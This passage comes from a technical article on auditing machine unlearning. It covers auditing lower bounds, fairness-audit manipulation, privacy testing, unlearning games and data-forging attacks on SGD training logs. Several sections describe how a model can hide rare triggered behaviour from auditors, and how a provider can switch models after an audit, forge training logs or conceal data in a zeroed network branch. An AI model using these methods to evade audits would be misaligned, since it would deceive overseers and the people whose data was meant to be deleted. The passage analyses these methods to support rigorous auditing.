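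and the error on at least one of the two models must be that large. Kandasamy, Jia and Yang (2024), in *Lecture 09*, prove the bound used in the third step and show that the best test, which chooses whichever model makes the transcript more likely, meets it exactly.

Srivastava's bounds are correct on this point, but they could be twice as strong, with Δ/2 in place of Δ/4. This follows from the general method in Han (2021), *Lecture 8*, because any estimate's distances from the two true risks add up to at least Δ.

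**The passive bound.** A passive auditor draws n independent inputs from the test distribution. A single input is a trigger with probability at most μ, and on all other inputs the models' answers have the same distribution, so one question and its answer separate the models by at most μ in total variation. Over n questions, 1 − TV is still at least (1 − μ)ⁿ. With Δ = νL, Le Cam's method gives

$$\text{worst-case average error}\;\ge\;\frac{\nu L}{4}(1-\mu)^n .$$

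When nμ is at most 1/6, this is at least 5νL/24.

For example, let μ be one in a million, ν = 0.2 and L = 1, and suppose the safe model has zero risk. The unsafe model then has a risk of 0.2. An auditor who ignored the evidence and always answered 0.1 would be off by 0.1 in either case. With 100,000 test questions, the sharper constant gives a minimum error of about 0.09, so the questions improve the guarantee by less than 0.01.

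**The adaptive bound.** An adaptive auditor may ask anything, including inputs that the test distribution would never produce. To defeat this auditor, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random, so that each input is a trigger with probability μ. Suppose, for simplicity, that the inputs are independent of one another. (Srivastava uses a weaker form of independence that is easier to compute.) As long as the auditor has found no trigger, the next new question hits one with probability μ, however cleverly the auditor chose it. The chance of any hit in n questions is therefore at most nμ. Without a hit, the transcript looks the same as the safe model's. The scatter makes an average share μ of real use into triggers, so the average gap between the risks is μL, and the stated result is

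$$\text{worst-case average error}\;\ge\;\frac{\mu L}{4}(1-n\mu).$$

When nμ is at most 1/8, this is at least 7μL/32.

The proof mistakenly uses the average gap from before the questioning, even though clean answers have since shown that the tested inputs are harmless. Suppose that users only ever send ten different inputs and the auditor tries all ten. The auditor then knows the risk exactly, but the formula still gives a positive error.

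An extra assumption repairs it. Let κ be the largest share of real use that any n inputs can account for. After a clean transcript, the average remaining gap is at least μL(1 − κ). Whatever risk the auditor then reports, its distance from the safe model's risk and its average distance from the hidden models' risks add up to at least that much. Since half of the coin tosses produce the safe model, the average error is at least

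$$\frac{\mu L}{2}(1-\kappa)(1-n\mu).$$

So the bound holds with its original constant whenever the tested inputs make up no more than half of real use. (Han's general method demands a minimum gap for every hidden model. An average gap is enough here because the error is a plain distance.)

Even after the repair, the adaptive bound is very small when triggers are rare. At μ = 10⁻⁶ and L = 1, it cannot exceed 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. An auditor who made no queries and reported the safe model's risk would be off by at most 10⁻⁶ on average. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an adaptive auditor could badly underestimate the harm a model will do.

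Srivastava acknowledges the reason in a remark. Randomly scattered triggers make up, on average, a share μ of any distribution of inputs, including those of real users, so this construction can't make triggers rare for the auditor and common in deployment. The passive bound allows that difference because the auditor sees only a test distribution, which may not resemble real use. If the auditor could sample real traffic, μ would equal ν. Triggers can stay hidden from an adaptive auditor and still be common in use only if somebody in deployment knows where they are. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have hidden behaviour that no efficient querying finds.

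### Carrying the bounds over to deletion

Srivastava writes about safety, so applying the theorems to unlearning takes some translation. The safe model becomes the retrained reference, the unsafe model becomes one that kept the newsletter, and the triggers become the revealing set. A reply has a loss of 1 if it gives Edith's address and 0 otherwise.

The translation needs two substantial assumptions. The first is that the candidate class contains a model for each place the leak might be. This is reasonable for a provider that can choose its model freely, but less so for an honest one that ran a known unlearning method. The second is that the model that kept the data matches the reference exactly outside the revealing set. Real attempts at concealment can fail to achieve an exact match. When Yang and Yeung tested their screen on models that routed questions about the deleted subjects elsewhere,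 it flagged 35 of 45 cases, because the routing made a detectable difference to the models' output distributions.

The bounds on verdicts carry over more easily than the bounds on risk. For a passive auditor, a + b is at least (1 − μ)ⁿ, and for an adaptive auditor facing scattered triggers, it is at least 1 − nμ on average. Neither bound depends on a loss or a guess about real use. They are also more relevant to a deletion certificate, which is a verdict on whether the model kept the data. If the revealing set is equally likely to be any of N sets, μ is 1/N and the adaptive bound becomes the n/N bound derived above.

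A real leak may also be partial, meaning that the model gives the address more often than the reference would, but not every time. Srivastava's extension of the bound to partial leaks is wrong for adaptive auditors. It multiplies the bound by 1 − c, where c measures how much the two models' replies to triggers differ. At c = 1 the replies differ completely, as in the main theorem, but the extended bound is zero. The verdict bounds need no correction, because a partial leak is harder to detect than a complete one. An auditor who can probe the model's internals faces a different limit, which depends on how accurate the probe is, not on how rare the trigger is.

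### What if the model can fit any answers?

An auditor who knows what kind of model the provider uses might hope to choose questions that work better than random ones. Under Yan and Zhang's standard for fairness audits, an audit is *manipulation-proof* to within a given margin if every model in the declared class that agrees with the recorded answers has a fairness score within that margin of the auditor's estimate. The estimate then stays accurate to within that margin even if the provider makes the kind of switch after the audit described earlier.

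Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if the class can fit any labelling of the inputs, no strategy is more manipulation-proof than random sampling. Their score is the difference between two groups' approval rates, which can range from −1 to 1. Let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the shares of the two groups that the auditor checks. After the audit, the company can still choose a model anywhere in a range of scores whose width is

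$$2-(s_1+s_0).$$

The company can approve or reject everyone the auditor did not check, so each group's approval rate can vary by the unchecked share of that group. The score is the difference between the two rates, so it can vary by the sum of the two unchecked shares. This range depends only on how many people the auditor checked in each group, not on which people they were or what the model answered, so a random sample with the same group sizes leaves the same range. If the auditor checks 10% of each group, the remaining range is 1.8 out of a possible 2. Checking 95% of each group reduces it to 0.1.

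In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how far such a company can move the score after the best possible audit. Suppose there are two groups of 500, and the model approves 300 people in one and 250 in the other, a gap of 0.1. The company could widen the gap by approving the 200 rejected people in the first group and rejecting the 250 approved people in the second. The auditor can block at most n of these 450 changes, and each remaining change widens the gap by 1/500. If n = 100, the company can still make 350 changes, which raises the gap by 0.7, to 0.8. In experiments with logistic regression and neural networks, the increases were smaller than the theoretical maximum because those models can't produce every possible labelling.

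Limited capacity does help a fairness auditor. Godinot and colleagues show this with a "dictionary", a model that stores m labels and answers 0 to every other input. Suppose there are 1,000 people, 300 in one group and 700 in the other, and the dictionary can store 50 labels. Before the audit, the range of possible scores is 50/300 + 50/700, or about 0.24. Each approval the auditor finds uses up one of the 50 labels. After 40 approvals, ten labels remain for everyone else, and the range is below 0.05. Answers about some people now constrain the answers about others, which never happens in a class that can fit anything. But if the memory is large enough to cover everyone the auditor did not check in either group, the range is the same as for unlimited models.

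They also measured the range for about 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees, on three datasets with up to 22,268 people. The auditor checked 10% of each dataset. The range grew with the model's capacity, which they measured by how well the model could fit random labels. On two of the datasets, the range came close to its maximum of 2.

The configurations that predicted best on new data, which an honest company would presumably choose, mostly had low capacity and left little room for manipulation. However, choosing the most manipulable configuration instead usually reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the smallest dataset, which covered 395 students. A dishonest company can therefore make itself hard to audit while losing little accuracy, even if it has to declare its model class beforehand.

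These experiments used small classifiers, so they don't show how freely a large language model could rearrange its answers. For deletion, though, a little freedom may be enough. A fairness score is an average, so moving it far takes many changed answers. A dictionary that can store only one label could change the score in the example by less than 0.005, so a fairness auditor could almost ignore it. But if a label of 1 means "reveals the address", the same dictionary is the single-leak class from the previous section, and certifying that the model has forgotten the address requires querying every input.

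## How many samples would verify a statistical deletion guarantee?

The audits described so far test one deployed model. But (ε, δ)-unlearning restricts a distribution over models, and the deployed model is only one sample from it, no matter how many questions the auditor asks.

Suppose Edith's company uses a procedure that retrains properly nine times out of ten and returns the original model the tenth time. If 2% of retrained models guess her address, as in the earlier example, 11.8% of this procedure's models give it (0.9 × 2% + 10%). The guarantee with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 allows at most 2.3%, so the procedure violates it. But nine times out of ten, the released model is a retrained one, and an auditor could read its every weight without finding anything wrong.

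The guarantee allows up to 2.3% of models to output the address, so a single sampled model that does so is strong evidence against the guarantee but does not disprove it.

To test the guarantee itself, the auditor has to rerun training and unlearning with fresh randomness and examine many of the resulting models. The earlier formula for random questions applies, with runs in place of queries. If one run in ten returns the original model, 29 runs give the auditor a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

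### Verifying is as hard as breaking

Differential privacy has the same problem, and its theory is further along. It requires that an algorithm's outputs on any two *neighbouring* databases, which differ in one record, satisfy the same pair of inequalities as unlearned and retrained models. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) derives how many outputs a tester needs to check this. With probability at least 2/3 in each case, the tester must pass an algorithm that is private and fail one that misses the guarantee by more than a margin α. Both error rates can therefore be as high as 1/3, and at those rates a pass only doubles the odds that the guarantee holds.

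They first prove that verifying privacy takes at least as many samples as breaking it. Suppose a tester needs r outputs from each database, and consider any algorithm that misses the guarantee by more than α on two neighbouring databases, D and D′.

1. An attacker receives r outputs and wants to know whether they came from D or D′.
2. The attacker knows the algorithm, so they run it r times on D to get a second batch.
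3. They give both batches to the tester. If the first batch came from D, the two have the same distribution, and the tester passes them with probability at least 2/3. If it came from D′, the tester fails them with probability at least 2/3.

The attacker can use the verdict to identify which database produced the outputs. So if exploiting a violation takes a million outputs, detecting it takes at least a million. Gilbert and McMillan conclude that an easily verified guarantee can't be strong.

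When δ = 0 (pure privacy), no finite number of samples can verify the guarantee. Suppose an algorithm gives a certain output once in a billion runs on D and never on D′. The ratio of the two probabilities is infinite, so no ε satisfies the definition, but a tester would need around a billion runs to see that output once. The same argument works with any number in place of a billion.

A positive δ lets the tester ignore such rare outputs, so a finite number of samples is enough. That number still grows almost in proportion to K, the number of possible outputs, if α is smaller than δ. The table gives the number of samples needed from each database, up to constant factors. In the last column, the algorithm's owner also gives the tester a description of the output distributions, but this description may be false. β is the smallest probability the algorithm gives to any output.

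| Guarantee | Samples only | Samples and an untrusted description |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | no finite number is enough | at least $1/(\beta\alpha^2)$; $\ln K/(\alpha^2\beta^2)$ is enough |
| δ > 0 | at least $K^{1-o(1)}$ and at least $1/\alpha^2$; $K/\alpha^2$ is enough | $\sqrt{K}/\alpha^2$ is enough |

The description helps even though the tester doesn't trust it, because checking a stated distribution takes fewer samples than learning it from scratch.

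To see what these bounds mean for Edith, suppose an auditor sorts models into K = 100 kinds, according to which of 100 houses each one names as hers. The auditor runs both procedures r times, unlearning in one case and retraining in the other, and counts how often each kind comes up. For every kind, the auditor takes the unlearned share minus $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the retrained share, and adds up the positive results. The procedure passes if the total is below δ + α/2. Gilbert and McMillan's analysis of this tester shows that it works with

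$$r=\frac{16K(1+e^{2\varepsilon})}{\alpha^2}.$$

With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.02, r is about 8.9 million for each procedure. At a minute per run, the whole test would take 34 years. A better tester might need far fewer runs, since their argument for the $1/\alpha^2$ bound rules out only testers that use fewer than about 270. But a margin of 0.02 is very loose compared with 10⁻⁸, which they give as a typical δ in differential privacy. A margin that small would take on the order of 10¹⁶ runs.

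Passing would also cover only this one question about Edith, because sorting the models into 100 kinds discards everything else about them. If the auditor instead treats the full list of weights as the output, even a toy model with 1,000 16-bit weights has about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ possible outputs.

### Do these bounds apply to unlearning?

Mathematically, the step from privacy to unlearning is small. Differential privacy compares one algorithm on two databases, and unlearning compares two procedures that should give similar models. Gilbert and McMillan prove their main bounds for two arbitrary distributions, which could just as well be the unlearned and retrained models. Before relying on the bounds, though, an auditor should check several things:

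- **Each sample must be a new run.** A thousand answers from one deployed model are not a thousand samples of the procedure.
- **The auditor must be able to sample both distributions.** This means retraining many times, which the provider adopted unlearning to avoid.
- **The runs must use the code that produced the deployed model.** Otherwise the test may be checking a procedure that the provider never used.
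- **The guarantee must specify which requests it covers.** Testing the procedure on Edith's page does not test it on other forget sets.
- **The lower bounds assume that the distributions could be anything.** If the auditor can justify a narrower candidate class, such as a fixed model plus Gaussian noise of known size, far fewer runs may be enough.

The last condition gives an auditor the most room. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, assume that the two distributions differ in a sufficiently smooth way, and K disappears from their bound. They construct *two-sample tests*, which check whether two sets of observations come from different distributions. One of these tests uses the *hockey-stick divergence*,

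$$\mathrm{HS}_\gamma(P\,\|\,Q)=\sup_S\,\big[P(S)-\gamma\,Q(S)\big].$$

If γ = $e^{\varepsilon}$, a procedure is (ε, δ)-unlearning exactly when this divergence is at most δ in both directions. The test uses some of the samples to estimate the ratio of each output's likelihood under P to its likelihood under Q, using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two outputs are. On the remaining samples, it compares how often the estimated ratio reaches γ under P and under Q.

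With r samples, the test has a high probability of detecting divergences down to a size proportional to

$$r^{-\frac{\theta-1}{2(\theta+1)}},$$

where θ lies between 1 and 2 and is higher for smoother differences. Even at θ = 2, the exponent is only −1/6, so detecting a divergence half as large takes 64 times as many samples, and detecting one a tenth as large takes a million times as many. The theorem leaves the constant unspecified and therefore gives no absolute sample size. The test may also do better in practice than the theorem promises.

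The test sets its threshold by shuffling the two samples together, which controls false alarms only when the two distributions are identical. A rejection therefore shows that the distributions differ, but a guarantee with a positive ε or δ allows some difference, so a rejection alone does not show that the guarantee was violated.

Ribero and colleagues see a related flaw in comparing unlearned models only with retrained ones. Unlearning may change a model in harmless ways that retraining would not, and a sensitive test will reject the model because of those changes. They propose testing whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. This test is more lenient, but an auditor needs both the retrained and original models to run it, and "closer to the retrained model" is a much weaker claim than (ε, δ)-unlearning. In *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*,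 Dine and Furon (2026) applied a version of this test to individual forget-set images. Gradient ascent did well overall even though it had wrecked the classifier.

### Refuting a claimed ε

An auditor who wants only to catch bad procedures can get by with far fewer runs. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, built an auditor that hides random choices in the forget set and tries to recover them from the unlearned model:

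1. The auditor sets aside a pool of training examples and divides it into m batches.
2. In each run, the auditor picks half of the batches at random, trains a model on them together with the retain set, and then unlearns them. The model never sees the other batches.
3. A guesser who doesn't know the choice examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches it trained on, abstaining on the least certain ones.
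4. The auditor counts the right guesses over all runs.

If unlearning were perfect, the guesser would be right about half the time. To do better, the guesser compares the model's confidence on each example with the confidence measured in earlier calibration runs, where the choice was known.

With two batches, a guesser's success rate gives a lower bound on ε. Each run trains on one batch, chosen with equal probability, and then unlearns it, and the guesser tries to tell which batch was used. Under (ε, 0)-unlearning, the probability of any resulting model must be within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of its probability under a reference that trained on neither batch. The probabilities under the two choices are therefore within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of each other, so the odds of a right guess are at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$. A guesser who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1,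 so ε must be at least ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. The published bounds also allow for sampling error and hold with 95% confidence.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues first tested methods that had no proof or whose proof they thought did not apply. They used a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes, and a character-level language model trained on Shakespeare. For CIFAR-100, they drew the forget set at random or from mostly separate classes. The table shows some of their lower bounds on ε.

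| Method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set only | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |

An ε of 80 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of $e^{80}$, or about 10³⁴, so these methods fall far short of any useful guarantee on CIFAR-100. Each setting took only 50 calibration runs and 10 test runs. The Hessian-based update, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights should change, has a published proof. Sarmasarkar and colleagues say that the proof assumes a convex loss, which this network does not have, and they regard the high bound as showing that the guarantee relied on an assumption that failed here.

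The bounds were small for methods whose proofs were considered applicable. With "model clipping", which limits the size of the weights and adds noise before fine-tuning, the bound was close to zero at every setting.

### Why a small lower bound certifies nothing

A lower bound of zero holds for every procedure, since ε is never negative. In the model-clipping results, some settings had a proven ε of 100,000, which permits almost any difference between the distributions, and the lower bound was still about zero. The audit therefore can't distinguish those settings from ones with a strong guarantee. The true ε may be far below the proven value, or the guesser may have been too weak to find what remained.

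The 0.17 for gradient ascent on Shakespeare is no more reassuring, because the same method scored 79.5 and 86 on CIFAR-100 and the Shakespeare result doesn't rule out a better guesser. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tried two simple problems with convex losses, where tighter audits are possible. For a proven ε of 5, a version of their audit that compares only two forget sets gave lower bounds of 0.29 and 1.45.

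The design also limits how large a bound the audit can report. For model clipping, there were six batches, so there were only 20 ways to choose half of them. Even if the guesser had been right in all 100 runs, the bound would have been about 3.2. For the unproven methods on CIFAR-100, there were 4,500 batches of one image each, and perfect guessing in ten runs would have given a bound above 1,000. The designs differ for a good reason: the proven methods limit the influence of each batch, so small batches would leave almost nothing to detect. But part of the gap between the proven and unproven methods could come from the audit itself.

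The published bounds also assume δ = 0, while proofs for such methods usually have a positive δ. Sarmasarkar and colleagues extend their bound to positive δ, but doing so multiplies δ by the number of possible guesses. With thousands of batches, that number is so large that the extended bound is useless even at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

A more direct argument avoids the difficulty. The reference model does not depend on the hidden choice, so guesses based on it succeed only by chance. Let $p_0$ be the probability of reaching some score by chance. Under (ε, δ)-unlearning, a guesser who sees the unlearned model reaches that score with probability at most

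$$e^{\varepsilon}p_0+\delta .$$

Suppose the guesser makes 3,000 guesses per run and, before the test begins, the auditor sets the threshold at 55% correct. Random guessing would reach that threshold about twice in a hundred million runs. If all ten test runs reach it, the auditor can reject ε = 10 with 95% confidence for every δ up to 0.7. An audit can therefore refute guarantees with a positive δ, although it still can't confirm them.

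### How many questions tell two models apart?

An auditor who has a retrained model can ask a narrower question, which is whether the deployed model answers like that one. Dine and Furon calculate how many queries this takes when the auditor sees only the class that each classifier predicts. Their measure of difference is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the retrained classifier gives answer y to some input with probability p(y) and the unlearned one gives it with probability q(y), then

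$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} .$$

The divergences of independent queries add up, so n queries carry n times the average KL. The auditor's verdict depends only on the answers, and processing data can never increase the divergence. If both error rates equal a, the verdict itself has a divergence of (1 − 2a) ln((1 − a)/a), and therefore

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{(1-2a)\ln\frac{1-a}{a}}{\text{average KL}} .$$

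For error rates of one in a thousand, the auditor needs at least 138 queries if the average KL is 0.05 and at least 69 if it is 0.1.

In one experiment, Dine and Furon trained a classifier to tell animals from vehicles and used eleven methods to make it unlearn its pictures of aeroplanes. The best result had an average KL of 0.48 on the forget set, so the formula requires at least 15 queries. The average KL between two independently retrained classifiers was 0.010, for which the formula requires at least 690 queries. An auditor who has a single retrained model and uses more than 690 queries might therefore reject another honestly retrained model.

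The formula gives the minimum number of queries for a particular way of choosing them, and the average KL can hide large values on a few examples. Suppose the KL is 10 on 1% of the forget set and zero on the rest. The average is 0.1, so an auditor who samples at random needs at least 69 queries. If the auditor knows which examples to use, the formula does not rule out success with a single query. Dine and Furon accordingly say that their analysis gives no (ε, δ) guarantee and no protection for individual examples. The analysis also compares two fixed models, so it does not cover what the procedure would produce on another run.

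### Replacing ε with a game

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, define unlearning without ε or δ, borrowing from the way cryptographers define secure encryption. They imagine a game between a challenger and an adversary who knows both the training and unlearning algorithms:

1. The adversary chooses a dataset. The challenger trains a model on it and hands over that original model.
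2. The adversary chooses a forget set. The challenger produces an unlearned model and, separately, a retrained one.
3. The challenger presents the two models in random order, and the adversary guesses which is which.

The adversary sees the weights of both models in the white-box version but can only query them in the black-box version. A method achieves *computational unlearning* if no efficient adversary can guess right with probability more than negligibly above ½. "Negligibly" means that the advantage over ½ shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as a security parameter grows.

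This is weaker than (ε, δ)-unlearning in one respect, because it ignores adversaries with unlimited computing time, but it is much stricter in others. Under (ε, δ)-unlearning with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an adversary who lacks the original model could be right up to 55% of the time, which is far more than a negligible advantage. The game also gives the adversary the original model, a case the (ε, δ) definition does not cover.

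Brimhall and colleagues played the game against four published methods, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. They ran 128 trials per setting and used two simple scores to distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones. The first was a membership-inference score. Several methods are designed to minimize this score, and they often reduced it below a retrained model's score, which made the unlearned models identifiable. The second score measured how much each candidate's answers on the forget set differed from the original model's. Unlearned models usually stayed much closer to the original than retrained models did.

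The adversary was right more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, and always right when the forget set was an entire class. One of the four methods, certified deep unlearning, adds noise to aim for an (ε, δ)-style guarantee. It is the Hessian-based update that Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited, although Brimhall and colleagues describe its guarantee as extending to non-convex losses. With a forget set of 1,000 images, the adversary identified the models this method produced every time, at all five noise levels from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹.

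They also prove that some methods can never win the game. If training is random and unlearning is deterministic, the adversary can run the unlearning algorithm on the original model and see which candidate matches the result. If training is deterministic, the unlearned model has to be identical to the retrained one. This is possible for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and can delete them.

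Another result concerns models that add noise to their answers for differential privacy. The provider could leave such a model unchanged after a deletion request and still satisfy the definition, but only with enough noise to make its answers look like those of a model that had learned nothing, because the adversary may choose the whole dataset as the forget set. Brimhall and colleagues note that this does not rule out adding the noise during training instead.

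The result about deterministic unlearning means that a company can lose the game even when its new model contains no trace of the deleted data. Suppose Edith's company stores the random seed from the original training run and, when she asks for deletion, retrains from the same seed without her newsletter. The new model never saw her page, and it has exactly the distribution that retraining should give, so this is (0, 0)-unlearning. But an adversary who has the original model and its seed can repeat the calculation and recognise the result every time, so the company would lose the game.

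## Does a model's behaviour determine whether data was deleted?

The limits so far come from seeing too little of a model or too few runs of a procedure. An auditor who knew the deployed model's answer to every possible prompt could settle the output claim by checking whether any answer gives Edith's address. Even that complete set of answers would not settle the knowledge and origin claims.

A model's answers don't settle the knowledge claim, because a network can store information that never affects them. The company could retrain without the newsletter page, attach the original model as a side branch, and multiply the branch's output by zero. The combined network would give exactly the same answers as the retrained model alone, but anyone who has the weights could change the zero to a one and ask where Edith lives.

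As for the origin claim, sometimes even the weights can't settle it.

### Can different data produce the same model?

For some simple learning methods, different datasets produce exactly the same model. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) gives the example of a learner that sets a threshold halfway between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. Suppose a lender refused applicants with incomes of £12,000 and £18,000 and approved others with £22,000, £30,000 and £41,000. The learner sets the threshold at £20,000. If the lender deletes the data of the applicant who earned £41,000 and retrains, the threshold is still £20,000, so nobody can tell from the model whether the lender retrained it or did nothing.

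Thudi and colleagues argue that something similar happens with neural networks. The usual way to train them is minibatch stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses a batch of b examples to adjust the weights w:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{batch}}\nabla L(w_t,x)$$

Here L is the loss and η the step size. Only the average gradient affects the weights, so another batch with almost the same average produces almost the same step. A company that has logged the weights and the batch at every step can exploit this:

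1. It finds every step whose batch contains the newsletter page.
2. For each one, it draws many random batches from the remaining data and calculates the step each would have produced.
3. It puts the closest match in the log in place of the original batch.

The edited log describes a training run that never used the page but still produced the deployed model. An auditor who recomputes the steps has to tolerate some rounding error, so a close enough match passes. Each check starts from the weights in the log, so small errors don't accumulate. Thudi and colleagues call this kind of edit *forging*. A company might also use forging to deny that it ever trained on the page, a possibility that *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines.

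In a test on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, forged steps with batches of 1,000 images produced weights about 10⁻⁶ away from the logged ones. When the replacement images came from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error was still below 10⁻⁴.

They also prove that forging becomes easier as batches grow. Suppose the steps that single examples would produce have a total variance of σ² around their mean. The average over a batch then has variance σ²/b, and by Chebyshev's inequality it lands further than some distance t from the mean with probability at most

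$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,t^2}.$$

Two batches that are both within t of the mean are within 2t of each other, so very large batches are nearly interchangeable. But the guarantee is weak at realistic batch sizes. If σ were 0.01 and t were 10⁻⁶, the bound would be uninformative for batches of 100 million examples or fewer. The existence theorem also assumes the forger can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new data. It proves only that some larger dataset containing the original is forgeable, and that dataset may not be the one the company used.

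Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor cannot establish unlearning from a model or its training log. In their view, the only auditable claim a company can make is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

Forging does not make every definition of unlearning based on the resulting models meaningless. It shows that training without the page *could* have led to the deployed model, but (ε, δ)-unlearning compares how often two procedures produce each model. Ordinary retraining picks its batches at random and would almost never pick the forger's sequence. Thudi and colleagues answer that one could change how often each batch comes up until the distributions match, but that is a different training procedure from the one the company claims to have used. Their practical advice holds either way, because a distributional guarantee still requires somebody to check that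 the company ran the procedure it covers.

### How good are the forgeries?

Later work disputes whether forging succeeds against a careful auditor. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which only one set of examples could have produced a training step, and an auditor can check them efficiently on saved weights. The conditions held at every checkpoint sampled in its experiments, including some that the earlier method had classed as forgeable. Baluta, who presented the paper, proposes using the test to resolve lawsuits by artists who say that companies trained on their work.

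The two results are compatible because Thudi and colleagues' definition allows a small error at each step, while the later paper's allows none. The later paper also found that small errors grow during training into clearly different final models, so a company that actually trained on the forged batches would not end up with the model it deployed. A check that restarts from the logged weights at every step can't detect this.

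Demanding zero error works only if the auditor can reproduce the training exactly. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much honest recomputations differ from the original. The table shows the largest errors for a small digit classifier with batches of 100.

| Settings | Same type of graphics chip | Different type |
|---|---|---|
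| Ordinary | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

They then ran the published forging attacks on four kinds of model. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest errors, or at least 100 times in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Replacing one example in a large batch was easier, with errors ranging from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest ones. In bfloat16, some were no larger than honest errors. But training usually goes through the data several times, and the forger has to replace the example each time. The replacements fit worst when the model's loss on the example is high, as it often is early in training.

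Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed auditor can catch the existing attacks, but they acknowledge that this depends on how much error the auditor tolerates. An auditor who sees errors of 10⁻⁸ on one chip and sets the limit there will reject an honest log with errors of 10⁻⁶ from another chip. If the auditor raises the limit to 10⁻⁶, the best forgeries Thudi and colleagues reported on a similar network come close to passing. So the auditor again has to trade false rejections against false acceptances.

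A better forger might produce exact matches. For fully connected networks trained on one example at a time, Suliman and colleagues argue that this is impossible. The reason is that a first-layer weight's gradient equals the gradient of that unit's bias multiplied by the input, so dividing one by the other recovers the input. (The division fails if the example switches off every unit in the layer.)

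Larger batches mix many examples, and different batches can then have identical gradients. For inputs with d numbers and a first layer with h units, infinitely many such batches exist whenever

$$db > h(d+b).$$

With 32 images of 784 pixels and eight units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so exact forgeries exist. With 100 units, the right side is 81,600 and the theorem no longer applies. The forged images can contain pixel values that no real image has. Nobody knows an efficient way to find forgeries that are valid images, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that there may be no such way. A forger who has to produce readable text is similarly restricted.

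Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, come at the problem from another direction and ask how much of the space of possible data would work as a forgery. For data with d dimensions and a gradient tolerance of t, they bound its volume by a multiple of

$$t^{(d-r)/2},$$

where r is smaller than d and depends on how the gradients vary with the data. If d − r is 10, a tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of ten billion. They infer that forgers need unusual data, which an auditor could spot by checking whether the batches look like the rest of the training set.

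That inference is less certain than the theorem. Almost no random data point would work as a forgery, but forgers search for the exceptions, which may look ordinary. The clearest case is a duplicate. If another website reposted the newsletter page, the company can swap in the copy, which produces exactly the same training step and looks natural.

All of these replies concern an auditor who has the training log. (Cryptographic proofs of the procedure, such as *zkUnlearner* (2025), need even more cooperation from the provider.) An auditor who has only the model's answers has no training steps to check, so none of the replies helps establish the origin claim from behaviour.

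### When the remaining data give the secret away

A properly retrained model can learn the address from the reposted newsletter, so finding the address in the company's model doesn't prove that the company failed to delete the data. To judge an answer, the auditor has to know what the retrained reference model would have produced. Yang and Yeung prove a theorem about when someone can work this out without the reference model.

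Their setting is a choice among several candidate models, one of which may have forgotten properly. It has these parts:

- A *world* w fixes the retained and forgotten data, the original model and the retrained reference.
- The loss $q_a(w)$ is candidate a's negative log-probability for the forgotten fact. A higher loss means that the candidate finds the fact less likely.
- The *forget level* τ*(w) is the reference's own loss on that fact.
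- The *round-trip residual* $r_a(w)$ comes from teaching the forgotten data to candidate a again. It measures how far the result is from the original model on other text.
- The distribution $\nu_w$ describes the original model's losses on comparable facts that it never learned.
- The *observables* X(w) are all the losses $q_a$, all the residuals $r_a$ and the distribution $\nu_w$.

A candidate is *adequate* if it is within a set distance of the reference and its loss is at least the forget level τ*. A *selector* is a fixed rule that picks a candidate using only X(w). It succeeds if its pick is adequate in every world under consideration. The forget level is *identifiable* if a single function g gives τ*(w) = g(X(w)) in all of those worlds. Under the theorem's two assumptions, a successful selector exists exactly when the forget level is identifiable.

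Suppose the company in Edith's case trained its original model on the newsletter and a parish register, two pages that both contain her address. After she asks the company to delete the newsletter, it produces two candidate models. It retrains model A without either page, and model B with the register but without the newsletter. In one world, the parish has also withdrawn its register, so the company must delete both pages. In the other, the company may keep the register.

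| | Probability of the address | Loss | Residual | Register withdrawn | Register stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 3.9 | 0.4 | adequate | too far from the reference |
| Model B | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 | loss too low | adequate |

The forget level is 3.9 if the parish withdrew the register and 0.5 if it didn't, but the original model and both candidates are the same files either way. If the auditor measures the residuals with the newsletter page and the same unrelated text in both cases, the observables are also the same.

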